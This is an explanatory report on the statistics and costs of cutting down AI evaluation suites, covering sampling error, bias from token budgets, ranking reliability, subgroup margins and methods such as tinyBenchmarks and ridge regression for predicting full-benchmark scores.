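# When a reduced test suite can stand in for a full AI evaluation

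## What an AI evaluation measures and the ways it gets cut down

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers run evaluations while building a model and again before releasing it. Outside testers (government institutes, nonprofits, a few companies) run them to find out, for instance, whether a new model could help someone break into computer networks or develop a biological weapon. Most evaluations use one or more benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks range from a handful of day-long projects to many thousands of multiple-choice questions.

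Running a full AI evaluation takes money, time and access to the model, and evaluators are often short of at least one, so they run only part of it. In this report, a *full suite* is the complete set of questions, repeats, budgets and measurements that the evaluator would run without these limits. A *reduced suite* is any version that omits or cuts back some of these. Whether it is good enough depends on what was cut and what the evaluator wants to conclude.

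### From one task to a score

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a benchmark for agents, which are models that work through a task in steps by issuing a command, reading the output and choosing what to do next. Each of its 89 tasks is an *item*, a unit with its own score. A model cannot run commands by itself, so the evaluator puts it inside a *scaffold*, software that manages its tools, memory and steps. There is usually also a *token budget*, a limit on how much text the model may read and produce while attempting one task (a token is a word or part of one). A grader, which may be an automatic check, a second AI model or a human expert, then marks the attempt.

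The same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators repeat tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) describes the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, where each agent tries each of 89 tasks five times, for a total of 445 attempts. A task's success rate is the average of its five results, and the agent's score is the average of the 89 success rates.

The cost of one benchmark is then roughly

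> items × repeats × (cost of one attempt + cost of grading it)

and the evaluator pays it again for every further benchmark and every further scaffold. Take PaperBench, in which an agent has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing platform of that name, gives about $400 in fees for each attempt with OpenAI's o1 model and $66 for a smaller AI judge to mark it. Twenty papers at $466 come to $9,320, with no repeats. Grading is the minor part here only because the judge is cheap. With o1 as the judge it would have cost about $830 a paper, twice the price of the attempt.

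### What a full run costs

AI evaluations required a lot of computing even before they tested agents. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a 2022 Stanford project, tested some 30 models on a wide range of language tasks. According to Hugging Face, each openly available model took between 540 and 4,200 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). Slides by Bommasani, one of HELM's creators, list 17 million queries and 12 billion tokens for the whole study, or about 700 tokens per query.

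Attempts at agent tasks are much longer. *CFAgentBench* (2026) has 40 construction-finance tasks, which each agent tries five times, and those 200 attempts used about 10.2 million tokens, or 51,000 per attempt. Some 97% of them were input. At each step the scaffold sends the model the whole record of the attempt so far, so if every step adds *c* tokens, an attempt of *n* steps makes the model read *c* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 of them. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. (Providers can discount text that the model has already processed, which softens this.)

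Hugging Face's tally from April 2026 gives an idea of the range. Many of the models behind it are no longer current.

| Benchmark | One evaluation | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HELM (2022) | one model, 42 scenarios | $85–$10,926 in fees, or 540–4,200 GPU-hours |
| ScienceAgentBench | one agent, 102 science tasks | $0.19–$77 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | one agent, 50 software issues | $4–$1,600 |
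| GAIA | one agent, general-assistant tasks | $7.80–$2,829 |
| MLE-bench | one agent, 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | one agent, 20 papers | about $9,500 |

The spread within a row comes from the choice of model, scaffold and token budget, and spending more does not reliably improve the score. On Online Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%.

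Repeating an evaluation multiplies its cost. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs many agents under common conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Developers also test many versions of an agent. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass over SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software bugs, at several hundred dollars for a leading model, and a development cycle can involve dozens of passes.

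### Why evaluators settle for less

Evaluations are limited by time and access as well as money. In July 2026 Axios reported, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that some testers were getting far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single rate-limited connection to the model with other testers and hit its usage caps before they could finish a large evaluation. Harder benchmarks were also becoming prohibitively expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a "hard mode" of one cybersecurity benchmark would require buying unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluator METR, thought that much of the trouble arose because companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side."

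The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *Optimal stopping* that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. At Claude Opus 4.1's list price of $15 per million input tokens, 200 million input tokens cost $3,000.

Comparing a model with people adds human labour to an evaluation. *Limitations*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, cites an evaluation of AI research skills in which the human comparison group spent more than 568 hours on seven tasks. The chapter also quotes the US and UK institutes, which called the findings of their joint 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet preliminary because they had limited time and finite resources.

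### What they leave out

An evaluator can collect less data from the same test by running fewer items or by running each item fewer times. Fewer repeats hide how consistent a model is. On *CFAgentBench*, the strongest model on single attempts, DeepSeek-V3.1, had a success rate of 67%, but it solved only 38% of the tasks on all five tries. The scores of the two Qwen models fell about half as much. A ranking based on single attempts would put the models in the wrong order for a finance department that needs the agent to work every time.

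Dropping whole benchmarks removes subjects from the test as well as questions. Using one scaffold instead of several saves a lot of money. Hugging Face reports one comparison that found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks. A score from a single scaffold reflects both the model and that scaffold. A smaller token budget ends long attempts early.

Grading can get cheaper too. PaperBench's Code-Dev variant grades the agent's code without running it. This halves the cost of an attempt and cuts grading from $66 to $10 a paper, but the evaluator no longer learns whether the code works. Finally, an evaluator may have less access to the model and less *instrumentation*, meaning whatever an evaluation records beyond the final score, such as transcripts or the model's internal activations.

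Some savings lose no information. Microsoft's *Making evaluations cost-efficient* (October 2026) describes an evaluation service that makes hundreds of thousands of calls to AI judges a day. Its engineers rearranged the judges' prompts so that the system could reuse text it had already processed. In agent evaluation traffic, the share of text reused rose from under 1% to roughly 70% on a typical day. An evaluator should look for savings like this before cutting anything from the evaluation.

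### Random error and bias

Suppose a model passes 620 of the 1,000 items in a full suite, for a score of 62%. An evaluator who runs 100 items picked at random might get 57% or 66% because of random error. Over many such draws, the scores would centre on 62%. Running more items reduces the error, but halving it takes roughly four times as many.

Now suppose the evaluator runs all 1,000 items but stops every attempt at one million tokens, and 150 of the tasks the model can solve take longer than that. The score is 47%. Repeating the evaluation a hundred times would only give a more precise estimate of 47%, because the error is bias, which more testing of the same kind doesn't reduce. AISI has found that evaluations with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer agents.

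A score is biased only relative to the claim it is used to support. METR (2026) describes the score at a fixed expenditure as the typical way to report an evaluation, and "47% at one million tokens" is a correct statement of that kind. The error is reading it as "this model can do 47% of these tasks".

Cutting a test suite can add random error or bias, depending on how the evaluator does it. Dropping 900 tasks at random adds random error, but dropping the 900 longest because they cost the most adds bias, probably raising the score, since long tasks tend to be hard. Running each task only once adds random error to the average success rate, but gives a badly biased estimate of how often an agent succeeds five times out of five.

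### Four uses of a result

How much an error matters depends on what the result is for. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023), a study of HELM, separates three uses: measuring how good each model is, ranking all the models, and finding the best one. Safety testing adds two more, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and finding rare failures. Finding the best model is a special case of ranking, which leaves four uses.

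If the aim is to estimate a score, the relevant measure is the *estimation gap*, the absolute difference between a model's score on the full suite and the evaluator's estimate of it from the reduced one. A gap of three points is harmless for most purposes.

A ranking can stay correct despite much larger errors in the scores. If a tight token budget lowers every model's score by 15 points, all the scores are wrong but the order is still right. The usual check is a *rank correlation*, which measures how closely two orderings of the same models agree. But tight budgets seldom lower all models' scores equally, and AISI warns that they can make comparisons unfair. A rank correlation can also be high when the order of the top models is uncertain. Perlitz and colleagues found that HELM's full set of questions was enough to rank models reliably overall but not to identify the best one, and concluded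 that "discussing the top model is pointless".

When an evaluation checks whether a model has reached a threshold, the evaluator needs a rough idea of the model's score to know how large the test must be. For example, a developer might promise extra safeguards for any model that solves half of a set of hacking tasks. An error of five percentage points wouldn't matter if the model's estimated score were 20%, but at 48% it would leave open whether the safeguards are required.

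Cuts in quantity most affect the detection of rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts will probably not occur in a hundred, so the reduced suite will not record it. A reduced suite can also miss rare successes at dangerous tasks, where, as AISI points out, a single success can be what the test is meant to find.

In the last two uses, a reduced suite is far better at showing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. CeSIA notes that an evaluation can confirm a capability but cannot prove its absence. If a model breaks into a well-built test system on the third of ten tasks, the evaluator knows that it can, and running the other 990 tasks in the full suite would not change that. Failure on all ten is much weaker evidence that the model can't, and safety decisions often depend on showing that a model lacks a capability.

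### Matching the full suite and measuring the model

All of this assumes that the full suite's result is correct, which it may not be. Perlitz and colleagues borrow the terms "reliable" and "valid" from psychological testing. A benchmark is reliable if its results stay the same under other equally reasonable choices, such as different questions or prompts. It is valid if it measures what the evaluator meant to measure.

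The full test suite in "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) is itself a selection. The paper lists what should ideally be measured before narrowing the list to what was measured. Even then, the suite covers 98 of the 112 possible combinations of its 16 core scenarios and seven kinds of metric.

Full suites can also miss a capability because of how evaluators run them. According to CeSIA, GPT-4 seemed unable to play Minecraft until researchers built a suitable scaffold around it. Trying to get a model to show its best performance is called *elicitation*. When elicitation is poor, the full suite underestimates the model, and a reduced suite that perfectly matches the full one reproduces the underestimate.

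In the original airline section of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, according to Hugging Face. A small, well-chosen subset of those tasks might match every agent's full score to within a point, but the idle agent would still score about 38%. Removing the tasks that an idle agent can pass would give a better measure of customer service, even though the scores would match the full suite less closely.

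## How much precision is lost when tests are removed at random

Removing items at random is the simplest way to shorten a test suite. It adds random error but no bias, and an evaluator can calculate the size of that error in advance. The error depends mainly on how many items are left and much less on the share removed. For example, 100 items from a suite of 10,000 give almost the same precision as 100 from a suite of 2,000.

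### The error on a single score

Suppose a model answers a share *p* of items correctly and an evaluator draws *n* items at random. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score on such a draw and the true value, is

> √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At 70% accuracy on 100 randomly chosen items, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points. About 95% of such samples give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the evaluator should report 70% plus or minus 9 points. With 400 items, the margin is 4.5 points.

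"The true value" can mean two things here. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger imaginary pool of similar questions. The formula estimates how far the measured score may be from the model's score on that pool, which is one way to define the model's ability. By this definition, the full suite also has a margin of error, which is 2.8 points for 1,000 items at 70% accuracy.

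An evaluator who only wants to know what the full suite would have shown has an easier job, because the items already run are part of the answer. In that case the standard error shrinks by a factor called the finite-population correction,

> √(1 − *n*/*N*)

where *N* is the number of items in the full suite. For a model with 70% accuracy and a full suite of 1,000 items, the 95% margins are:

| Items run | Margin for the model's ability | Margin for its full-suite score |
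| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | ±12.7 points | ±12.4 points |
| 100 | ±9.0 | ±8.5 |
| 250 | ±5.7 | ±4.9 |
| 500 | ±4.0 | ±2.8 |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 | 0 |

The correction hardly matters when the subset is a tenth of the full suite, but it matters a lot when the subset is half. *New Report*, the February 2026 announcement of guide AI 800-3 from NIST, the US standards agency, calls the first target *generalized accuracy* and the second *benchmark accuracy*. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A reduced suite can therefore correctly reproduce the full suite's result that model A beats model B, even when the full suite is too small to show that A is better at the subject.

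The zero in the table's last row holds only if the model gives the same answer every time. Otherwise some error remains, because the model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on another. Miller works through a case where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. In that case, randomness in the model's answers accounts for two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error), and differences between questions account for the other third. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, but repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds.

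New questions therefore add more precision than repeats when both cost the same to run. In Miller's case, 400 attempts spread over 400 questions give a standard error of 2.5 points, while four attempts at each of 100 questions give 3.5. How much repeats help depends on the task. The models that NIST tested averaged about 83% on both a reasoning task about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies, but they answered individual fallacy questions less consistently, so repeats would help more on that task.

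Miller advises against lowering a model's sampling temperature, which makes its answers less random, as a substitute for repeats. Doing so changes the behaviour under test and can turn random variation in its answers into fixed differences between questions. A model that was right 60% of the time on a true/false question is now always right, and one that was right 40% of the time is always wrong. In his example, the variance between questions triples, the error of a single pass stays the same, and repeats can no longer reduce that error.

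### Small samples

The 1.96 rule relies on scores following a bell curve, which is only roughly true when there are few items. If a model gets 19 of 20 right, the rule gives 95% plus or minus 9.6 points, which extends past 100%. If the model gets all 20 right, the rule gives a margin of zero.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations in which they knew the true score. A 95% interval should contain that score 95% of the time, but with 100 items the usual interval did so 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates the error by resampling the results, also fell short.

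Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson score interval, a 1927 formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval as a replacement. The Bayesian interval is calculated by assuming that every success rate is equally likely, then updating on the results. For 19 successes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%. For 20 out of 20, the lower end is about 84% with both methods. The "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval is also safe, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary.

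Miller recommends the bell-curve formula, which others criticise, but they disagree mostly about small suites, since all these methods give nearly the same answer on a thousand independent items. An evaluator who cuts a suite from 2,000 items to 50 also has to change the formula.

### Items that resemble each other

So far each question has counted as independent evidence, but in many benchmarks questions are related because they share a text, a code repository or a template. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping in the results of one of Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 points to 1.34. About 1,040 unrelated questions would have given the same precision.

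An evaluator can remove most of DROP's questions with little loss of precision. Keeping one question per passage removes 94% of the questions and raises the standard error from 1.34 to about 1.8 points. The same cut would have quadrupled the standard error if the questions were unrelated.

When an evaluator takes *m* items from each group, the variance grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect,

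> 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *ρ* is the correlation between results on items from the same group. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the formula on real results. One of the benchmarks was GSM-Symbolic, which has many versions of each school maths problem, all generated from one template. For the small maths model he ran, *ρ* was 0.74. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates varied with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 100 problems from only 10 templates, the figure was 9.2.

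By the formula, those 100 problems from 10 templates give about as much precision as 13 unrelated ones. Going from five problems per template to ten doubles the number of problems but lowers the error by only about 2%. An evaluator who overlooked the grouping would report 95% confidence intervals that contain the right score only about half the time.

Grouping has a weaker effect on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 code repositories. For a typical agent, *ρ* is about 0.04. The score on a random set of 40 tasks has a standard deviation of 7.1 points. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories, the standard deviation is 9.0 points, so the score is about as precise as one from 26 random tasks. The smaller choice of repositories also added bias. Qiu gave large and small repositories the same chance of selection, which lowered the average score by three to four points.

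When items are drawn one at a time from the whole suite to estimate the full suite's score, grouping doesn't reduce precision, because the sample is spread across the groups. The simple formula with the finite-population correction still holds. Grouping matters when an evaluator keeps or drops whole groups, which is tempting if each group needs its own software environment. It also matters for any claim about ability beyond the suite.

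When a reduced suite has only a few groups left, its own results aren't enough to estimate how much groups differ. Qiu tried resampling whole repositories to get a 95% interval. With two repositories, the interval contained the right score only 53% of the time, and with one repository it never did. He instead estimates *ρ* from earlier models' results, which are often public. Using ten earlier SWE-bench submissions, he predicted the loss of precision for a typical new one to within 3%, as long as the reduced suite covered at least two repositories. The prediction also needs the finite-population correction, because a reduced suite can include most of the repositories, such as eight out of ten. Without the correction, his predictions were off by 13% to 35%.

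### Comparing two models

Evaluators often care more about which of two models is better than about either model's score. When the models are tested on different random items, the errors in their scores add up. Much of that error cancels if both are tested on the same items, because an item that both pass or both fail doesn't change the gap between their scores.

On each item the difference between the models is +1, 0 or −1. If they disagree on a share *d* of the items and the true gap is *δ*, Miller's formula for paired differences reduces to a standard error of

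> √((*d* − *δ*²)/*n*)

Take two models that disagree on 20% of items, with the better one winning 12% and losing 8%. The gap is 4 points and the variance per item is 0.20 − 0.04² = 0.1984. For a gap of 4 points to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual bar for statistical significance, the evaluator needs

> 1.96² × 0.1984/0.04² ≈ 480 items

This number of items is a minimum, because in about half of such evaluations the observed gap will be smaller than 4 points and so not statistically significant. Detecting the difference 80% of the time takes about 970 items, calculated by replacing 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84. If the models took separate sets of items and scored 70% and 66%, each would need about 2,130.

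Miller's own example, which uses a three-point gap and different assumptions about the scores, requires 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. By the same arithmetic, a test with 100 shared items would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap were about 12 points or more.

The finite-population correction also applies to gaps between models' scores. If the evaluator only wants to know which model leads on a particular 1,000-item suite, and both models answer consistently, about 490 items give the same precision as 970 would without the correction. If there are no more items to add, asking each question several times can help. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

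### Why a good ranking can hide bad comparisons

With many models, the usual summary is a single number for the whole ranking. One such number is *reliability*, the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. If an evaluator keeps a fraction *k* of the items at random, the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing predicts that a reliability of *r* becomes

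> *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In a suite with a reliability of 0.98, real differences account for 98% of the variance in scores and noise for the other 2%. Cutting the suite to a tenth of its length multiplies the noise variance by ten, so the ratio of real variance to noise becomes 98 to 20 and the reliability falls to 98/118, or about 0.83.

Whether the 90% saving is worth the lost reliability depends on which models are compared. Suppose the evaluator compares only similar models, whose abilities spread a third as widely. Their real variance is then a ninth of what it was, or about 11 parts. With the same items and noise as before, the full suite still has a reliability of 0.84, but the short one has 11 parts of signal to 20 of noise, which gives a reliability of 0.35.

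Rank correlations have the same weakness, and *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measures how much they hide. The paper uses stored answers from several hundred models on public leaderboards, covering four sets of questions: MMLU, a broad exam; MMLU-Pro, a harder version; BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks; and GPQA, 448 graduate-level science questions. The first three each have about 5,800 to 12,000 questions.

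In each of 50 trials, the researchers split a benchmark in half at random and treated one half as the full suite. They then used six methods to draw subsets of 10 to 1,000 questions from it. Two methods were forms of random sampling, and the other four chose questions using the answers of up to 300 *source models*, which had already been run on every question. For each pair among 50 other models, the researchers checked whether the one that scored higher on the full suite also scored higher on the subset. They sorted the pairs by the size of the score gap on the full suite.

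From this they defined the *minimum detectable ability difference* (MDAD), the smallest full-suite gap between two models at which the subset ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time. If a subset has an MDAD of 5, an evaluator can usually trust it to rank models 5 points apart, but not models 2 points apart.

This is a much easier standard to meet than statistical significance, because the better model only has to come out ahead, by any margin. For the two models above, which disagree on 20% of items and differ by 4 points, the formula gives about 90 items for getting the order right 80% of the time, compared with 970 for detecting a significant difference that often. The measured results are similar, with random sets of 100 MMLU-Pro questions having an MDAD of 4.4. An evaluator who sees one model ahead by a point on such a set has learned very little, even if the set's MDAD is acceptable.

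With only 10 questions, even the best selection method could not reliably order models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, or less than 6 points apart on BIG-Bench Hard. Ten questions chosen at random from MMLU could reliably order only models at least 20 points apart. When two models were 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, 10 questions ranked them correctly at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

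The rank correlations looked better. The best 10-question set from BIG-Bench Hard had a Kendall's tau of 0.73 with the full ranking, which means that 13 or 14 of every 100 pairs were in the wrong order. But the models' scores on that benchmark ranged from 25% to 75%, so most pairs were far apart and almost any test would order them correctly. The mistakes are mostly among close pairs, which are usually the ones people need a test to compare. The correlation also depends on how widely the scores are spread. Ten questions from GPQA, where scores ranged only from 21% to 45%, had a tau of 0.43 and the same MDAD of 6.

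Random sampling caught up with the other methods as the subsets grew. By about 250 questions it was competitive on the three larger benchmarks, and every method had an MDAD of 2 or less. The same was true on GPQA at 200 questions, which is nearly all of the half that served as its full suite. Random sampling needs no source models, so an evaluator who can run 250 questions has little reason to use another method for ordering models.

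Yauney and colleagues also looked at a more practical case, 32 instruction-tuned models (trained to follow requests) with 8 billion parameters each. Most scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, every method had an MDAD of at least 5 points, and 51% of the pairs differed by 5 points or less. A pair below the threshold may still come out in the right order 70% of the time, so the researchers slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that these comparisons are unlikely to be preserved. Still, 25 questions are too few for choosing between two such models. Even with 1,000 questions, 21% of the pairs were too close for most methods to rank reliably.

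A model's rank also matters. With 25 questions, two thirds of the top model's comparisons with the others were above the 5-point threshold, compared with one third for a model in the middle. A developer can use a much smaller test to check whether a new model clearly beats the others than to choose among several middling versions.

These results come from models that are no longer current, tested on multiple-choice and similar questions with a single graded answer. Halving the benchmarks had a limited effect on the results. When the researchers used each subset to predict the order of models on the unused half, the MDAD rose by at most about half a point. The increase was larger, often more than a point, when they drew separate subsets for each subject.

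### Subgroups

A suite that is large enough as a whole may have few items on any one subject, language or group of people. BBQ is a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) used a 2,000-item version with about 180 items in each of 11 categories, such as age, religion and disability. It tested three openly available models on this version and on one with images, first with all the items and then with subsets of a half and about an eighth of them.

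For a model with 90% accuracy, the approximate 95% margins are:

| | Full set | One eighth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All categories | ±1.3 points (2,000 items) | ±3.7 points (250 items) |
| One category | ±4.4 (about 180 items) | ±12 (about 23 items) |
| Gap between two categories | ±6.2 | ±17 |

The cut makes every margin of error about 2.8 times as wide. The overall score started out precise enough to remain useful, but the category scores did not. If the model were 10 points less accurate on questions about disability than on questions about religion, the full set would probably show the gap and the reduced set probably would not, though the overall score would look fine in both.

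Random removal can also leave small groups with no questions at all. BBQ's questions have finer labels for the demographic groups they mention, and some of these groups had no questions left in the half-size subset. If questions are drawn independently, a group of five has a 3% chance of losing all of them when half the questions are removed, and a 51% chance when seven eighths are removed. El Kady and colleagues kept related questions together, so if a group's questions all belonged to one case, they would all be kept or all be removed.

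Their measurements of the overall scores are consistent with this. At half size, average accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +1.3 points. They drew five subsets at each of the two sizes, and results varied more between the smallest subsets than between the half-size ones in all 18 comparisons of model, dataset and measure. The worst case was Qwen3-VL on the image questions, where the standard deviation rose from 0.8 points at half size to 2.9 at the smallest size.

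That spread understates the error because the five subsets shared many items, so an evaluator who relied on their agreement would have been far too confident. Google's Gemma-4-12B scored 91.8% on the full text set. On the smallest subsets it averaged 94.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so all five scores were too high. The formula gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for 250 items, so an error of 2.3 points is not unusual.

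El Kady and colleagues also found large shifts within particular categories, but those came from running the models at lower numerical precision, not from removing items. The argument that subgroup results degrade first therefore rests on the arithmetic.

An evaluator who needs subgroup results should therefore base the size of the test on the smallest group. Estimating a model's accuracy in one category to within 5 points takes about 140 items when accuracy is around 90%. Eleven categories need over 1,500 items, so three quarters of the 2,000-item set has to stay. Reproducing the full set's category scores to within the same margin takes about 80 items per category, or 860 in total.

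## Choosing a small set of questions from past models' answers

Random sampling treats every item as equally useful, but evaluators often have per-item results from many models that have already been run on the full suite. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, has such results for hundreds of models. Evaluators can use them to learn which items models tend to pass or fail together, and which separate strong models from weak ones.

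Methods that use these records have two stages. The evaluator first uses the source models' item-by-item results to pick a small subset of items. The evaluator then runs the *target model*, the new model under test, on only that subset and predicts its full-suite score from its answers. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, point out that both stages are old statistical problems. The first is choosing the most useful variables, and the second is predicting a number from them.

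### Why some items are redundant

Suppose four source models have taken a ten-item test, with these results:

| Items | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 5, 6, 7 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 8, 9 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 10 | right | right | right | right |
| Full score | 100% | 70% | 60% | 10% |

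Any model that got item 1 right also got items 2, 3 and 4 right, so an evaluator learns nothing more from running all four than from running one. One item from each row is enough, and item 10 can also be dropped because every model passes it.

A new model, E, gets items 1 and 8 right and item 5 wrong, so its plain average is 67%. A better estimate weights each answer by the number of items in its row and assumes that E passes item 10. That gives 4 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 7 out of 10, or 70%.

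Item 8 is redundant as well, though this is harder to see. The source models passed it whenever they passed item 1 or item 5. With *x*₁ and *x*₅ standing for the results on those two items (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the number of right answers is

> 1 + 6*x*₁ + 5*x*₅ − 2*x*₁*x*₅

for all four source models. Two items now do the work of ten.

The saving depends on E behaving like the source models. If E gets item 1 right but items 2, 3 and 4 wrong, its true score is 40%, not 70%. The perfect fit is also weak evidence for the formula, because a formula with four adjustable numbers can match almost any four scores. With few source models, an evaluator can easily mistake coincidences for real patterns.

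### Grouping items that models pass or fail together

Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) based their method in *Anchor Points* on this kind of redundancy. They worked with classification tasks and used each model's confidence, the probability it gave to the correct answer, which contains more information than whether it was right or wrong. They measured how strongly the source models' confidence correlated between each pair of items. They then used a clustering algorithm to choose a few items, the anchor points, so that every other item correlated as strongly as possible with one of them. Each anchor point's weight is its cluster's share of the benchmark, and a target model's score is the weighted average of its confidence on the anchor points.

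Vivek and colleagues tested this on six language tasks with 87 combinations of model and prompt. Sets of 1 to 30 anchor points ranked the models better than random items did. In one case, they used 60 source models to choose 30 anchor points from an 872-item test. They then used another model's answers to those 30 items to predict its answers to the other 842, and about 92% of the predictions were correct. That model was Falcon-7B.

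The weighted score is better suited to ranking models than to estimating their accuracy. Two items can be perfectly correlated even if every model is much more confident on one than on the other, so an anchor point may represent items that are harder or easier. Later researchers adapted the method to right-or-wrong results and used it to estimate accuracy, but its estimates have been poor.

### Filling in the missing answers

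Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, took their method from school and university testing. *Item response theory* (IRT) is a statistical model that gives each test-taker an ability and each item its own difficulty and discrimination. In the two-parameter version, the chance of a right answer is

> 1/(1 + exp(−(*αθ* − *β*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *α* is the item's discrimination and *β* sets its difficulty. A model whose ability equals *β*/*α* has an even chance.

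An item with *α* and *β* both equal to 1 gives a model of ability 0 a 27% chance of passing and a model of ability 2 a 73% chance. An item with both equal to 3 gives them chances of 5% and 95%, so it separates the two models much better, although both items give a model of ability 1 a 50% chance. Maia Polo and colleagues let ability have several dimensions, since a model may be good at law and poor at algebra. *θ* and *α* are then lists of numbers, and *αθ* is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

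The method has four steps:

1. Fit the IRT model to the source models' results on the full suite, which gives every item its own *α* and *β*.
2. Group items with similar values into, say, 100 clusters, and keep the item nearest the centre of each.
3. Run the target model on those 100 items and find the ability that best explains its answers.
4. Use that ability to calculate the target's chance of passing every item it did not take, and average these chances with its real answers.

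If the IRT model is wrong, the filled-in answers are biased, however many items the target takes. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore mix this estimate with the cluster-weighted average of the real answers, which has little bias but more random error. The weighted average gets a share of

> *b*²/(*b*² + *v*)

where *b* is the estimated bias of the filled-in score and *v* is the variance of the weighted average. If the bias is 3 points and the weighted average has a standard error of 2 points, the real answers count for 9/(9 + 4), or 69%. With a quarter as many items, the standard error would be 4 points and their share 36%.

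In 2024, Maia Polo and colleagues tested their method on MMLU, using the answers of 395 models to about 14,000 questions. They used three quarters of the models to choose 100 questions and tested the method on the remaining quarter. The estimated scores differed from the full MMLU scores by about 2 points on average, and by no more than about 4 for all but one very weak model. For a model with 70% accuracy, a random sample would need roughly 340 questions to give the same average error. The method also remained fairly accurate on 40 models specialised in fields such as biology, finance or code, while clustering questions by raw right-or-wrong patterns became less accurate.

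A later method, metabench, also uses IRT but chooses items differently. According to Bowyer and colleagues, its developers divide the range of abilities into bins and keep the most informative item for each. In the two-parameter model with a single ability, an item's information is *α*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of passing, so the best item for a given ability is a discriminating one that models of that ability pass about half the time. They then use a flexible regression to predict a score from the answers. Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) report in *Scales++* that metabench shrinks the Open LLM Leaderboard to less than 3% of its size, but that its developers needed results from more than 5,000 models.

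### Regression on a random sample

An evaluator can also pick the items at random and put all the effort into the prediction. The source models' results on the sampled items are the inputs, their full-suite scores are the outputs, and a regression learns how to get from one to the other. With 50 items and perhaps 60 source models, ordinary regression would fit the coincidences along with the real patterns. Ridge regression limits this by penalising large weights. It finds the weights *w* that minimise

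> Σ(*y* − *w*₀ − Σ*wᵢxᵢ*)² + *λ*Σ*wᵢ*²

where *y* is a source model's full score, *xᵢ* is its result on item *i*, and the first sum runs over the source models. A larger *λ* keeps the weights smaller.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. They made a random three quarters of the models the source models and treated the rest as targets, then repeated the experiment 100 times. These are the average estimation gaps, in percentage points, for five of the methods:

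| Choice of items and prediction | 50 items | 100 items | 200 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, plain average | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Random, ridge regression | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge regression | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

With 50 items, ridge regression on a random sample cut the gap by an average of 37% across the benchmarks. The IRT-based method from tinyBenchmarks cut it by 30%. Searching through 10,000 random subsets for a good one increased the reduction only to 42%.

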